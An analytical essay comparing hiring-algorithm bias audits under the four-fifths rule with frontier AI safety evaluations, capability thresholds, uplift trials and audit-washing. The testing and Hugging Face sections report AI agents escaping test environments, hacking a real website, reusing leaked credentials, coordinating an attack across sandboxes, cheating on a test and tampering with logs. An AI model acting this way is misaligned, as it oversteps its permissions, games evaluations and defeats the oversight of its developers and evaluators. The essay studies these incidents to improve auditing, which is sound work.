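After measuring something, an auditor still has to decide whether the result is good enough. US regulators have had a simple numerical threshold for this in hiring since 1978. Frontier developers mostly describe what a dangerous model could do and decide for themselves whether a model fits that description.

### The four-fifths rule

A selection rate is the share of a group's applicants that an employer or its software selects. An impact ratio compares two such rates:

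selection rate = number selected ÷ number of applicants

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against job discrimination, and three other federal agencies issued the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Under the guidelines, the agencies generally treat an impact ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discusses how employers should assess adverse impact when they use AI to select people. New York City's law on hiring tools also relies on impact ratios.

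Suppose a hiring tool selects 60 of 200 men and 33 of 150 women. The selection rates are 30% and 22%, so the impact ratio is 0.22 ÷ 0.30 = 0.73, and the tool fails the rule.

The gap could still be luck. The tool selected 93 of the 350 applicants, or 26.6%. If it treated men and women alike, the gap between two groups of this size would have a standard error of:

√(0.266 × 0.734 × (1/200 + 1/150)) = 0.048

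The observed gap of 0.08 is about 1.7 standard errors (z ≈ 1.7), below the 1.96 usually required for significance at the 5% level. A tool that treated the sexes alike would produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the impact ratio runs from 0.51 to 1.06, so the tool might select women at about half the rate of men or might slightly favour them. With twice as many applicants and the same selection rates, z would be 2.4 and the gap would be significant, though the ratio would still be 0.73.

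Conversely, a large employer can pass despite a statistically significant disparity. If it selects 30% of 10,000 men and 27% of 10,000 women, the ratio of the two rates is 0.9, so the employer passes. But it has selected 300 fewer women than men, and the difference in rates has a z-score of about 4.7, which nearly rules out chance.

Under the federal guidelines, regulators can find adverse impact even when the ratio is above 0.8, if the difference is both statistically and practically significant (EEOC, 2024). They can excuse a ratio below 0.8 if the numbers are small and the difference isn't significant. They can also look at a longer period or at similar employers that used the same procedure. An employer that kept no records may fare worse than one with a bad ratio, because regulators can infer adverse impact from the missing data if the employer also has unusually few workers from a group.

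An employer whose procedure clearly fails can still defend it by showing that it is valid, for example that people who score well on it also do the job well. The employer must also look for an equally valid procedure with less adverse impact.

### What a ratio takes for granted

The rule depends on several features of hiring that dangerous AI models mostly lack.

A bias audit of a hiring algorithm uses outcomes that have already happened. The auditor can count the applicants the employer selected and those it rejected. In a safety audit of a frontier model, waiting for enough biological attacks to calculate a rate would be unacceptable.

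It also uses a comparison group. The women's rate of 22% counts as low only because the men's is 30%, so the auditor doesn't have to decide what the right rate would be. A tool that picked people at random would usually pass, given enough applicants. A model that gave men and women equal help with a nerve agent would also pass, with an impact ratio of 1, even though it would be unsafe.

The auditor needs many cases too, and in the example 350 applicants weren't quite enough.

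Finally, the rule measures harm as an average. If the tool had selected women at the men's rate, it would have chosen 45 instead of 33. The ratio reflects those 12 lost chances but barely changes when the tool rejects one excellent candidate for an absurd reason. An average is less suited to weapons risks, where a single success could matter more than a thousand failures.

Even when all these conditions hold, a ratio can mislead if the auditor counts the wrong outcome. A tool that accepts 98% of men and 92% of women has a ratio of 0.94, which is close to parity, but it rejects women four times as often as men. Likewise, if one model refuses 99.9% of dangerous requests and another refuses 99%, their refusal rates are nearly equal, but the second complies ten times as often.

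### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. It doesn't require comparing groups, because it describes what somebody could do with the model.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability levels. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the Critical level could create unprecedented routes. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

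The descriptions vary by subject. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains the one for cybersecurity. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

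OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, then unreleased. Because of that doubt, it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. In September, it named Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*. The August decision reversed the burden of proof that applies in hiring, where an employer with a poor ratio and few applicants often gets the benefit of the doubt.

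Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. The wording below paraphrases the version of its policy from July 2026.

| | CB-1: known kinds of weapon | CB-2: new kinds of weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Who is using the model | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
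| What the model does | Significantly helps them make or obtain a weapon and use it | Replaces a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Possible harm | Catastrophic damage | Damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but, with some uncertainty, not CB-2. In November, it decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached CB-2 either.

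Neither threshold includes a number. Careful people could disagree about how much help is "significant", or about whether a model has replaced a specialist if it does nine-tenths of her work. Anthropic concedes that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### Elicitation

Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to bring out the most a model can do. The evaluator might let the model reason in writing before answering, give it tools, train it further on the task, or keep the best of many attempts. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out written reasoning or repeated attempts, though it thought it probably hadn't underestimated its models by much.

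A bias auditor usually wants to see a hiring tool working as employers use it, because ordinary use does the harm. Someone attacking a frontier model looks for the best prompts, tries again after each failure and needs to succeed only once. If a model writes a working cyberattack in 5% of attempts, an attacker with 50 tries has a 92% chance of getting at least one. An auditor who reported only the 5% average would badly understate the danger.

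This calculation assumes that the attacker can tell which attempt worked. That is often easy in cybersecurity, where he can run the program and see what happens. A novice with 50 sets of instructions for growing a virus may not know which to trust, and testing each could take weeks. The model's best attempt is therefore a better guide to cyber risk than to biological risk.

As with red-teaming, an evaluator's best result usually shows only the minimum a model can do. A model can score too high because it cheated or had already seen the answers, but most weaknesses in elicitation make a model look safer than it is. In a bias audit, by contrast, a small sample of job applicants can mislead the auditor in either direction.

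### Testing with the safeguards lowered

To measure what a model can do, evaluators sometimes need a version with fewer safeguards than the public gets. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards in biology and cybersecurity (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

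When Fable's filters block a biology question, Anthropic has an older model, Opus 5, answer it instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Testing Fable's knowledge of viruses through an ordinary account would therefore partly test Opus 5. Comparisons over time would also be unreliable. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, so Fable could appear to have learned a dangerous skill when Anthropic had only loosened a filter. The UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the underlying model before its release.

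Evaluators who test a model without its safeguards learn little about what customers can get the product to do. To find that out, they need a separate test in which they try to get past the safeguards.

Lowering safeguards also makes the test more dangerous. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute asked models to break into a simulated network. It turned off GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber filters and gave the models internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models and another developer's went beyond the simulation in 19 events, and that GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of them. In one, it registered accounts with outside companies and reused a login token that another developer's agent had left in public. The Institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

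The testing firm Irregular told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The fictional target shared its name with a real website, and a model broke into the real one. Both evaluators were trying to measure realistically the most a model could do, and in both cases the model used some of those capabilities on real systems. Bias auditors don't usually face this trade-off when they test a hiring tool more thoroughly.

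### When the tests find nothing

An evaluator makes 50 attempts to get a model to do something dangerous, and all of them fail. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)^50. She can find the highest rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, by setting that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^50 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

A model that succeeds almost 6% of the time would therefore still pass her test one time in 20. That rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts, or 3 ÷ 50 = 6%.

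At that rate, an attacker who also made 50 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success, because the formula sets the rate she can't rule out at the level where 19 out of 20 such runs would produce a success. The evaluator's clean result is not very reassuring if attackers can make as many attempts as she did.

The same arithmetic shows how easily she could miss a rare success. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is:

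1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63

She would miss the danger 37% of the time.

These figures assume that the attempts are independent. Fifty rewordings of one request may all fail for the same reason, and could provide little more evidence than a single attempt. The figures also apply only to the method she used. If the model needs a particular tool to succeed, 10,000 attempts without that tool will not show what the model can do with it. A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also distort the result, and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models did.

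The statement "We found no dangerous capability" could describe five careless attempts or 5,000 good ones, so a useful report would give the number of attempts, the method and the highest success rate the evaluator could not rule out.

### People with and without the model

Human uplift trials also use a comparison group. Researchers give some participants an AI model and others only ordinary resources, then compare how well they do. Without the second group, an evaluator might attribute to the model help that anyone could find on the internet.

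In an early trial by Anthropic, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans, but a person who can write a good plan may not be able to carry it out. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed no such trial for the six other developers it covered, which included OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

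In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with practical laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus not known to cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions and try each task as often as they liked, but nobody taught them the techniques. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

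The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of 77 people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

Dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.79. This is the same calculation as an impact ratio, and the result is just below four-fifths. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result doesn't show that AI held the novices back. AI might have cut their chances to about a quarter or multiplied them by more than two and a half.

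Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Some other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% of people grew cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis designed after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

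We can't learn much from any of this about the models of late 2026. The newest models in the trial were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out in August 2025, near the end of the trial. The models in the trial often gave the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes. People may also have become better at using AI. The participants had only four hours of training in how to use it, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

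The trial is also more relevant to CB-1 than to CB-2, because its participants were novices. For CB-2, Anthropic asked experts to work on demanding problems with Mythos 5.2, and the blogger thezvi quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the experts' submissions without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, but no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said that they couldn't have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. These estimates are much quicker to get than the results of an eight-week trial, but they are weaker evidence, because the experts had to guess how they would have done without AI.

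### Numbers and judgement

Critics of numerical rules say that companies will satisfy the number and ignore everything else, and the four-fifths rule gives companies several ways to do that. In the worked example, the employer selected 33 women and needs only 36 to reach a ratio of exactly 0.8. It could select the three highest-scoring women it rejected without fixing whatever made the tool score women lower.

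The guidelines also call for records from employers by sex and by race, but not by the two combined. A tool could screen 100 applicants from each of four groups and select 40 white women, 40 Black men, 20 white men and 20 Black women. Men and women would have equal selection rates, as would Black and white applicants, so both ratios would be 1, even though the tool selected Black women at half the rate of white women.

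The guidelines also have a "bottom line" rule, under which regulators won't usually expect an employer to examine each part of a hiring process if the whole process has no adverse impact. A screening tool might pass 50% of men and 35% of women, a ratio of 0.7, after which interviewers select 40% of the remaining men and 52% of the remaining women. Overall, the employer selects 20% of men and 18.2% of women, so it passes with a ratio of 0.91, and regulators would normally leave the tool alone. The interviewers' higher selection rate for women doesn't help the women whom the tool rejected. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a good bottom line doesn't protect an employer when rejected candidates sue over one part of the process.

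So the criticism is correct about what a numerical rule permits, though these examples can't show how often employers exploit it. Such a rule also has an important strength, which is that anyone with the employer's records can calculate the ratio and get the same answer as the employer.

An outsider can't do this with CB-2. Anthropic writes the threshold, chooses most of the tests and judges the results. In February 2026, when deciding whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for AI research, it admitted that such assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

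A company can also change a threshold's wording. CB-2 used to describe a model that helped moderately resourced teams with expert support. Since May 2026, it has described a model that can replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic called this a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The new version sounds harder to reach, but outsiders can't be sure because neither version contains a number. thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 and thinks Anthropic's decisions are usually good, but he complains that the company doesn't say what result would have changed its mind.

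Adding a number would not necessarily fix this. Anthropic's threshold for AI research already has one. Anthropic reaches it if a model could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly explains much of a doubling in the pace of AI progress, meaning two years' progress in one. If developers normally increase the effective scale of their models ninefold in a year, through more computing power and more efficient methods, they would have to increase it 81-fold (9 × 9). That definition is precise enough, but Anthropic has to compare the actual pace with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, which nobody can observe.

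In November 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). thezvi reports that METR estimated the speed-up from AI at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3, for an internal model newer than Mythos 5.2. These estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

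Four days after that report, Anthropic published a document saying that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner and Beacon Bot, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. But few outsiders could have predicted either statement from the word "double".

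Developers sometimes use their discretion to be more cautious. Anthropic declared this threshold met before it had conclusive evidence from its current models, and OpenAI restricted Astra because of preliminary results. A rule requiring a set score on a specific test could have delayed both decisions. Fixed rules can also make testing worse. Anthropic used to require new tests every three months. In 2024 it finished one round three days late, used the extra time to improve elicitation, and then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The reason was sensible, but the change also shows how easily a developer can alter a requirement it set for itself.

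For frontier models, the developer's discretion is the more serious worry. An employer may game the four-fifths rule, but it can't lower the pass mark from 0.8 to 0.7. A frontier developer can rewrite its threshold and then judge whether its own model has crossed it. It could reduce this problem by stating before each test which result would count as crossing and how much effort it will put into eliciting the model's capabilities. It could still act before the threshold is crossed if something worrying turned up.

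Somebody else could also make the decision. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in November 2026 for government agencies or licensed organisations to test frontier models, and for regulators to have the power to block a release. Regulators would still need judgement to apply a threshold like CB-2, but they wouldn't lose sales if a model failed.

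## Scope, and the problem of audit-washing

Even when the pass mark is clear, an audit result covers only what the auditor examined. A hiring tool that satisfies the four-fifths rule does so for specific groups, at a specific cut-off score and in a specific pool of applicants, but companies that advertise the result often leave these details out.

A company is audit-washing when it uses a weak or narrow audit to claim more assurance than the audit gives. As with greenwashing, it takes credit for work it hasn't done. *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), a paper by Goodman and Trehu for the German Marshall Fund think tank, warned that weak audits, or audits without clear standards, could give false assurance and cover up harmful or even illegal practices.

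An honest audit can also miss something. Suppose an auditor tests a hiring tool on 5,000 applicants, finds no gap between men and women, and publishes her method. Somebody later discovers that the tool marks down people who stammer. Her report was still accurate if it said she had looked only at sex. If she had looked for other gaps and missed this one, she made an ordinary mistake. The vendor would be audit-washing if it told employers that her audit showed the tool was fair to everybody. It could do this without altering her report, and perhaps without meaning to mislead anyone.

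Audit-washing also differs from fairwashing, in which a company deceives its auditor. A company that audit-washes misleads the people who hear about the audit, though the auditor may well have seen everything she asked for.

### HireVue's video interviews

HireVue sells software that employers use to interview job applicants by video and score their answers. The company claimed to measure traits such as "cognitive ability" and "emotional intelligence". The privacy group EPIC (2021) complained to the Federal Trade Commission that these tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias. About a year later, on January 12, 2021, HireVue announced that it was giving up facial analysis and published an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), Cathy O'Neil's firm.

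ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of HireVue's products: ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, including students. The software scored recorded answers and psychometric games on eight traits, such as adaptability and teamwork. The employer then interviewed the highest-ranked candidates, rejected the lowest-ranked and had a person review the rest.

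ORCAA describes its audit of HireVue as "an extended conversation that ORCAA helped to facilitate and document". It asked HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the software could fail them. It then ranked their concerns and agreed with HireVue on what to do about each.

This led to at least one useful discovery. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score because the videos contained too little speech or sound. Minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know", so the software set aside more of their videos. HireVue began scoring short answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in how often videos were referred to a person. ORCAA doesn't report what scores these candidates then got.

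ORCAA's audit left out HireVue's custom assessments, which predict results that a client chooses, such as sales. It checked whether the software's scores matched those of trained human reviewers or psychometric tests, but not whether people with high scores did their jobs better. If a reviewer was biased, software that matched the reviewer's scores would reproduce the bias. ORCAA also took HireVue's word for which repairs the company had made, and its report gives no impact ratio for any real assessment.

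ORCAA wrote that HireVue ensured every assessment met the main legal standard for fair hiring. But under the process it describes, HireVue withheld an assessment only if the adverse impact was both large and statistically significant. When the evidence was partial or inconclusive, HireVue advised clients not to use the assessment to disqualify candidates. In those cases, fair treatment of applicants depended on clients taking the advice.

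In its press release, HireVue (2021) called the audited product "a representative use case", although ORCAA had written that it was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". ORCAA's main finding was that "the assessments", meaning the ones it had examined, worked as advertised with regard to fairness and bias. When HireVue quoted this finding, it replaced "the" with its own name in square brackets, so the sentence seemed to cover all its assessments. HireVue had more than 700 customers at the time.

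HireVue could reply that ORCAA had encouraged it to pick a challenging case, and that a product that passes a hard test will probably pass an easy one. This argument is reasonable for similar products, but not for the custom assessments, which predict different things.

A critic whose article Low (2021) reposted thought HireVue cared more about favourable press than about real self-examination. Lindsey Zuloaga of HireVue gave this view some support in *Industry leadership* (2021) by announcing further audits "to affirm the efficacy of our solutions". An audit that might find a product ineffective can't have that purpose. But HireVue did publish ORCAA's report, so anyone could compare it with the press release.

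SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, written for human resources managers, said that HireVue's audit wasn't comprehensive but still called the use case it examined representative. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* looked at early audits of hiring software and concluded that auditing alone wouldn't produce accountability. It recommended specific standards for audits, enforced through regulatory oversight.

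### The source code at pymetrics

The auditors of pymetrics got much deeper access. Job applicants play 12 short games, and the company's software compares their play with that of the employer's best workers, typically 50 to 100 people. Before releasing a model, pymetrics tests it on a reference group, usually of more than 10,000 past players who have given their race and sex. It promises to release the model only if the impact ratio is at least 0.8, both when the model passes the top half of players and when it passes the top 30%.

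*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team from Northeastern University checked this promise in the summer of 2020. The team spent a day with pymetrics' staff, read internal documents and received eight of the files in which the company's data scientists build models: a blank template and seven from completed projects, including one with all its data. To check that these files matched the real product, the team watched an employee build and release a model. pymetrics didn't know beforehand which tests the team would run.

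In the contract, signed in March 2020, the auditors agreed not to challenge the choice of the four-fifths rule or the categories of race and sex. They also agreed not to examine combinations of the two, so they could have missed a tool that was unfair only to Black women. As computer scientists, they didn't try to judge whether the games measured anything relevant to a job. They also didn't check the annual tests that pymetrics said it ran on real applicants.

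pymetrics paid the university rather than the auditors, and paid in full before they delivered their findings. They could publish anything except source code, data and internal manuals, as long as they gave pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem first. The company could comment on drafts, but the auditors had the final say. Wilson, in *Algorithm Audits*, posted the contract, the budget, a lightly redacted final report and his agreement not to work for a competitor.

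The team had five questions:

- Did the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? It did, for all seven groups that pymetrics tested.
- Did the models use race or sex as inputs? They didn't.
- Could a client get a biased model past the test by supplying bad data? A dishonest client might, for example, have one employee play the games 50 times and pretend to be 50 people. The auditors tried to corrupt the data in various ways, but every biased model either failed the test or came out corrected.
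- Could a careless or malicious employee release a biased model? Nothing in the software prevented it. pymetrics relied on a checklist of over 100 questions and a review by another data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.
- Could the treatment of missing data hide bias? pymetrics replaced missing values with the median, and some groups had significantly different patterns of missing data. But the model they examined also passed when the auditors tested it with other ways of filling the gaps.

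They concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to the limits they described.

Wilson and colleagues defend working with pymetrics mainly because it gave them access. Companies won't show their code to outsiders if a competitor might copy it, so somebody has to agree terms with them. They also argue that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, few academics or journalists could afford to do them, and graduate students would work for nothing. They report that pymetrics was interested in combinations of race and sex but saw a risk of being sued if it chose a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators didn't recognise.

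The argument about access is convincing, because nobody could have answered the question about careless employees from an applicant's account. The legal risk explains why pymetrics wanted to leave a question out, but a Black woman applying for a job still couldn't learn from the audit whether the tool treated Black women fairly.

### From a narrow answer to a broad one

In both cases, the auditors gave an answer to a narrow question that could easily pass for an answer to a broad one. Wilson and colleagues asked whether the code enforced a particular rule on a particular reference group. An employer or applicant wants to know whether the tool is fair. To get from one to the other, a reader has to assume several more things:

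| Further assumption | What the audit established about it |
|---|---|
| Real applicants resemble the reference group | Some reassuring data from pymetrics, but no direct check |
| The games measure abilities that matter for the job | Out of scope |
| Testing race and sex separately is enough | Out of scope by agreement |
| The client uses the standard version | One of the seven completed projects had heavily modified code, and the finding doesn't cover custom versions |
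| The product hasn't changed since summer 2020 | No claim |

Each of these five assumptions may be quite plausible, but they are less likely to all be true. If each is 90% likely and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is only 59% (0.9^5 = 0.59). So even if the narrow finding is certain, the broad one could be only slightly more likely to be true than false.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) later examined what happened to real applicants, using 4 million applications from 3 million people, all screened by one vendor's algorithms. Stanford University (2026) names the vendor as pymetrics and says the applications were for nearly 2,000 positions between 2018 and 2022. Bommasani and colleagues found clear racial disparities in the outcomes. According to Fortune (2026), they also found that combining positions into groups of occupations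 was enough to hide adverse impact at individual positions.

Suppose, for example, that two jobs each attract 100 Black and 100 white applicants, and the tool passes half the white applicants for both. It passes 35% of Black applicants for one job, a ratio of 0.7, and 48% for the other, a ratio of 0.96. Across both jobs, it passes 41.5% of Black applicants, so the combined ratio is 0.83 and the tool appears to comply.

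This doesn't prove that Wilson and colleagues made a mistake. A model can pass on the reference group and then fail on the people who apply for a particular job, and they said explicitly that they hadn't audited the tests on real applicants. But an employer who took their paper as proof that the tool was fair in use would have relied on something the researchers never checked.

### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

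The investigation of the Hugging Face breach, which METR and Redwood published in August 2026, was also narrow. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood carried it out. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators had agreed on seven questions with OpenAI in advance, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that they were unpaid. They concentrated on July 7 to 13, the period that OpenAI had set as the scope.

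Reuters reports that they planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They spent six, over three visits, and got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have had to base their findings on the incomplete set.

Within these limits, METR and Redwood learned a lot. They found that OpenAI had put the agents in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments), but the agents had still exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a shared board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They also found that within four hours the agents had worked out a universal way to cheat on the test, and that the agents had tried to tamper with logs, so even a complete set of records needed checking.

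But these findings are about how the agents behaved, as the report's title makes clear. They don't establish that OpenAI's controls were adequate, that its managers made sensible decisions before the breach, or that nothing similar happened in other months. Someone who hears only that OpenAI had an independent investigation could easily assume it covered all of these.

METR itself had called for broader investigations of serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted investigators to ask what motivated the agents and how training and deployment produced those motives. Transcripts can help identify the motives, but tracing them to training is much harder for researchers who can't even query the main model.

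According to Reuters, the investigators, METR and Redwood, said they had changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They also said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. In the report, METR said that any redactions important to the conclusions were marked in the text.

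They also admitted they had worried that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting it.

I find the defence credible on the facts. Three people with professional reputations would be taking a large risk if they hid an important finding, and they volunteered the information that makes their report look weaker. The defence is less reassuring about emphasis. A company can audit-wash without removing any facts if it gets the auditor to put the reassuring ones first, and readers can't tell how much OpenAI's feedback changed the order or tone.

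Still, METR and Redwood did much more to prevent a misreading than most auditors do. They put "brief" in the title of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* and opened with a statement about redactions. A commenter on the LessWrong version blamed OpenAI alone, for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for the investigation's independence. The commenter wanted OpenAI to allow the kind of access that US air crash investigators have. The comparison is fair about access, but air crash investigators have legal powers, while METR and Redwood were working by invitation.

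### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state how confident readers should be in their conclusions. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which depend on what the auditor can see and how much she has to take on trust.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best auditing anyone did in early 2026, and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

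An AAL-3 auditor assumes even less and covers the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. At AAL-4, she can also rule out that the company has deceived her about anything important. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet. The evidence on faked answers and test recognition shows why AAL-4 is so demanding. The auditor would have to confirm that the model she tested was the one in use, that the records were genuine and complete, and that the company hadn't hidden another model.

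If ORCAA had used this scale, its audit would have reached AAL-1 at best, because it relied on HireVue's documents and assurances and examined one kind of product. An employer who knew the scale would have been more cautious. But HireVue could still have announced that its assessments worked as advertised, according to an AAL-1 audit of a representative use case. Readers would have known from the level how far to trust the finding, but not that the audit excluded custom assessments.

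A level could also become a marketing label. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate body to oversee auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. Without such a body, a friendly auditor could award a higher level than the audit justified. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage, who co-founded a nonprofit to promote such audits, says the proposal gives only a vision and that real auditing standards need much more detail. He calls AEF-1, a first standard written by a group of evaluators, an early "bronze standard".

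### Audit cards

Staufer and colleagues have proposed audit cards, which report the context of an evaluation in a standard form. A card covers who the auditor is, the scope, the method, the access and other resources she had, how she protected the process from interference, and who reviewed the work. Goyal and colleagues mention the cards as a way to standardise evaluations and record the level and type of access. For the HireVue audit, a card might have looked like this:

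| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Auditor | ORCAA, a consultancy working for HireVue |
| Scope | Fairness of ready-made assessments for early-career jobs; excludes custom assessments; not necessarily representative |
| Method | Interviews, a ranking of concerns, a review of HireVue's documents |
| Access | Staff, documents and outside groups |
| Protection from interference | HireVue chose the use case, with advice from ORCAA |
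| Review | ORCAA didn't verify the repairs |

The card suits the HireVue problem better than an assurance level does, because anyone comparing it with the press release would notice that the two contradict each other over "representative". But ORCAA had already put this information in its report, with the warning about the use case near the top of the second page. Readers were misled because they saw the press release, which HireVue would have written with or without a card.

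A card would probably have prevented the misreading only if HireVue had been required to print it, or at least its line on scope, beside any finding the company quoted. An auditor could put that requirement in her contract. She could also require the company to let her check its announcement for accuracy before publication, as companies ask to check her report. Neither condition requires new technology or access to trade secrets, though a company that wanted an audit for publicity might look for an auditor who didn't insist on them.

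A card should also include dates. ORCAA did its work in April and May 2020, and HireVue published the results eight months later, after changing several of its products. Brundage and colleagues argue that findings about AI systems can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with a list of the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

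### The model or the whole company

Brundage and colleagues also argue that auditors should examine companies as well as their models. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which someone examines one part of a system and draws a conclusion about the whole. In their view, risk comes from the combination of software, computing hardware and how a company makes decisions, so a rigorous test of a single model can't establish whether its developer is safe.

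The Hugging Face breach is a good example. An evaluator who had tested one copy of the main model might have found that it was good at hacking and willing to cheat, but she would have been much less likely to predict that hundreds of copies would organise themselves on a message board. To judge the risk, she would also have needed to know that OpenAI planned to run the copies with reduced safeguards, and how well the company had tested the controls around them.

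The pymetrics audit supports the same conclusion on a smaller scale. The software allowed an employee to release a biased model without testing it, so the company's promise depended on a checklist and a colleague's review. A team that audited only the models would have missed both this weakness and the safeguards against it.

Some harms are spread across companies, so even an audit of one whole company would miss them. Bommasani and colleagues studied people who had applied to ten positions that used pymetrics' algorithms. Fortune reports that 4% of them were rejected for all ten, more than would be expected if each employer had decided independently. An employer could audit its own hiring, find nothing wrong, and still be one of ten that rejected the same person for much the same reason. Only someone with data from many employers could find the pattern.

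Auditing models one at a time also has advantages. A claim about a single model can be precise enough to test, such as whether it can write a working attack on a certain kind of software, and another evaluator with the same access can repeat the test. An auditor who examines an entire company has to rely more on interviews and judgement, and her conclusion is likely to be vaguer, which makes it easier to misuse. A developer could quote a conclusion like "sound safety practices overall" in support of almost anything.

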